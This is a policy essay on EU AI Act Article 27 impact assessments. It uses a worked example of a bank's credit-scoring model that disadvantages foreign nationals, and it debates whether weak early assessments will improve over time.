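The 15-point gap does not prove that the model is unfair, because foreign nationals at this bank may earn less or have more debt. A loan they cannot repay would harm them as well as the bank. A better test is whether foreign nationals repay as reliably as other borrowers with the same risk score.

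The bank lends when the model predicts at most a 4 percent chance that the borrower will default within a year. The bank looks at past borrowers whose predicted risk would be just within that limit. Of 1,000 nationals, 40 defaulted (4 percent), as predicted, but of 500 foreign nationals, 10 did (2 percent). Near the limit, the model predicts about twice the actual risk for foreign nationals, so the bank probably turns away some who are safer than the nationals it accepts. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in forty.

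The bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. If its loan officers used to accept only the safest foreign applicants, that could also explain foreign borrowers' lower default rate. The bank therefore looks for a cause in the model and finds that it gives great weight to years of credit history in the country, so a nurse who arrived three years ago and has always paid her rent scores like someone who has never paid a bill.

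The table gives the bank's answers under the six headings of Article 27, in a formal and a substantive version.

| Required heading | Formal assessment | Substantive assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Processes** | "The model supports staff in assessing loan applications." | "The model scores every application. Anyone below the limit receives a refusal unless a loan officer intervenes." |
| **Period and frequency** | "Continuous use, about 40,000 applications a year." | "The same. We will repeat the tests below after twelve months." |
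| **People affected** | "Adults who apply for a consumer loan." | "About 30,000 nationals and 10,000 foreign nationals a year. Two migrant advice centres told us that lenders ignore their clients' rent payments." |
| **Specific risks** | "The model may contain bias. The provider has tested it and reports good results." | "The model approves 60 percent of nationals and 45 percent of foreign nationals. Near the limit it overstates foreign nationals' risk. We would refuse hundreds of people a year who would have repaid, and some would turn to more expensive lenders." |
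| **Human oversight** | "Trained staff can review any decision, in line with the provider's instructions." | "Officers re-examine the 2,000 refusals closest to the limit, at most 15 a day each, and record how often they overrule the model." |
| **Measures if risks materialise** | "Customers may use our complaints procedure." | "The credit committee suspends the model if the gap exceeds 12 points. Refusal letters mention the model and explain how to ask for a review." |

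The formal answers are all true, and the bank could write them without running any test. It then buys the model and starts using it.

The bank that wrote the substantive answers postpones the launch by three months. It asks the vendor to let applicants with a short credit history submit twelve months of rent payments instead. In a new test, the model approves 60 percent of nationals and 52 percent of foreign nationals, which amounts to 700 more approvals of foreign nationals a year. Most of the remaining gap reflects lower incomes and existing debts, and default rates near the limit are now similar for both groups.

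A provider of hiring software told FRA that removing one kind of bias can have unknown effects on other groups, so the bank compares results by sex and age before and after changing the model. Nationality is only a rough substitute for ethnic origin, because many citizens belong to ethnic minorities. Another company FRA interviewed still uses it because it has nothing better.

A year after the launch, the bank repeats the count, again with 10,000 foreign applicants. It has approved 60 percent of nationals and 51 percent of foreign nationals, so the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 9. That means 600 more foreign nationals have received loans than would have under the model as first offered. They miss payments no more often than other borrowers near the limit. Most of the loans are less than a year old, so the bank sets a later date to check defaults.

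The bank has a commercial reason to do this work, because it gains customers who repay. A benefits office doesn't have that incentive, since it saves money each time it wrongly refuses a family. But even the bank has a reason to prefer the formal version, because the substantive one puts a 15-point gap in writing, and a refused applicant's lawyer might obtain it.

### Whether a weak start is a stage

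Even if most of the first assessments look like the formal version, there is a good argument that they would still be a useful start, because an organisation cannot review a system that nobody has described. To complete the first form, someone has to list the system, name the people it affects and sign the result.

The German experience fits this argument. Within two years of the act taking effect, nearly every large company in UN Global Compact Network Germany's sample had a risk analysis, and a few had started to learn from the results. The construction group Hochtief, for example, treats any violation as a high risk the following year and checks whether it has recurred. Only 27 of the 254 companies track recurrence, but most of the others now have a risk analysis on which they could build such a check.

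Supervisors and courts also learn in stages. BAFA first asked whether companies had a complaints procedure, and found more to criticise when it moved on to their risk analyses. French companies waited more than six years for a court to explain how specific a risk map has to be, and La Poste's plan improved during its dispute. The AI Office could revise its template after seeing how deployers fill in the first version. On this view, judging Article 27 by its first two years would be as premature as judging the French law by companies' 2018 plans.

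The opposite argument is that this progress depended on yearly repetition, which let reviewers compare one year with the next. A city that buys benefits software in 2028 may not have to write another full assessment until it replaces the software.

Reuse could entrench the early assessments more directly, because deployers may rely on them in similar cases. Assessments written in 2030 would then be based on weak ones from 2028. Once an authority has received several hundred such forms without objecting, a lawyer can reasonably tell a client that the forms meet the standard. American judges came to accept untested grievance procedures in a similar way.

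Time alone has brought little improvement elsewhere. The investors' association FIR gave French companies the same score for stakeholder dialogue two years running. In FRA's interviews, greater awareness of discrimination since 2020 had not necessarily led to better assessments. CECU describes RisCanvi, a Catalan system that has estimated prisoners' risk of reoffending since 2009 and influences decisions on leave and parole. The authorities have reviewed it at least twice and commissioned an outside audit in 2023, but other outside assessments found that it tended to overestimate risk and gave harsher results for prisoners with mental health or addiction problems. CECU campaigns for stricter rules, and some of those assessments used limited samples. Even so, journalists and academics brought much of this to light, although the system's owner had had more than a decade to do so.

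Supporters of the first argument could reply that RisCanvi never had to undergo an assessment like Article 27's. The politics are harder for them to answer. Germany began to cut back its act in its third year, before the companies and BAFA had much time to learn. EU data rules are still changing too. ECNL sees the greater threat to fundamental rights in the Data Omnibus, a companion package that was still under negotiation when it wrote. If that package weakened the DPIA, deployers would be copying from a less thorough document.

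If weak assessments are only an early stage, the forms that deployers submit in 2031 should contain refusal rates, successful appeals and changed plans that were missing in 2028, even where no complaint or inspection prompted the additions. If weak assessments are permanent, the later forms will be better written but no more specific. In most cases only the deployers and the market surveillance authorities will have both sets of forms, so researchers would have to persuade an authority to compare them, or request them from public bodies under national laws on access to documents.
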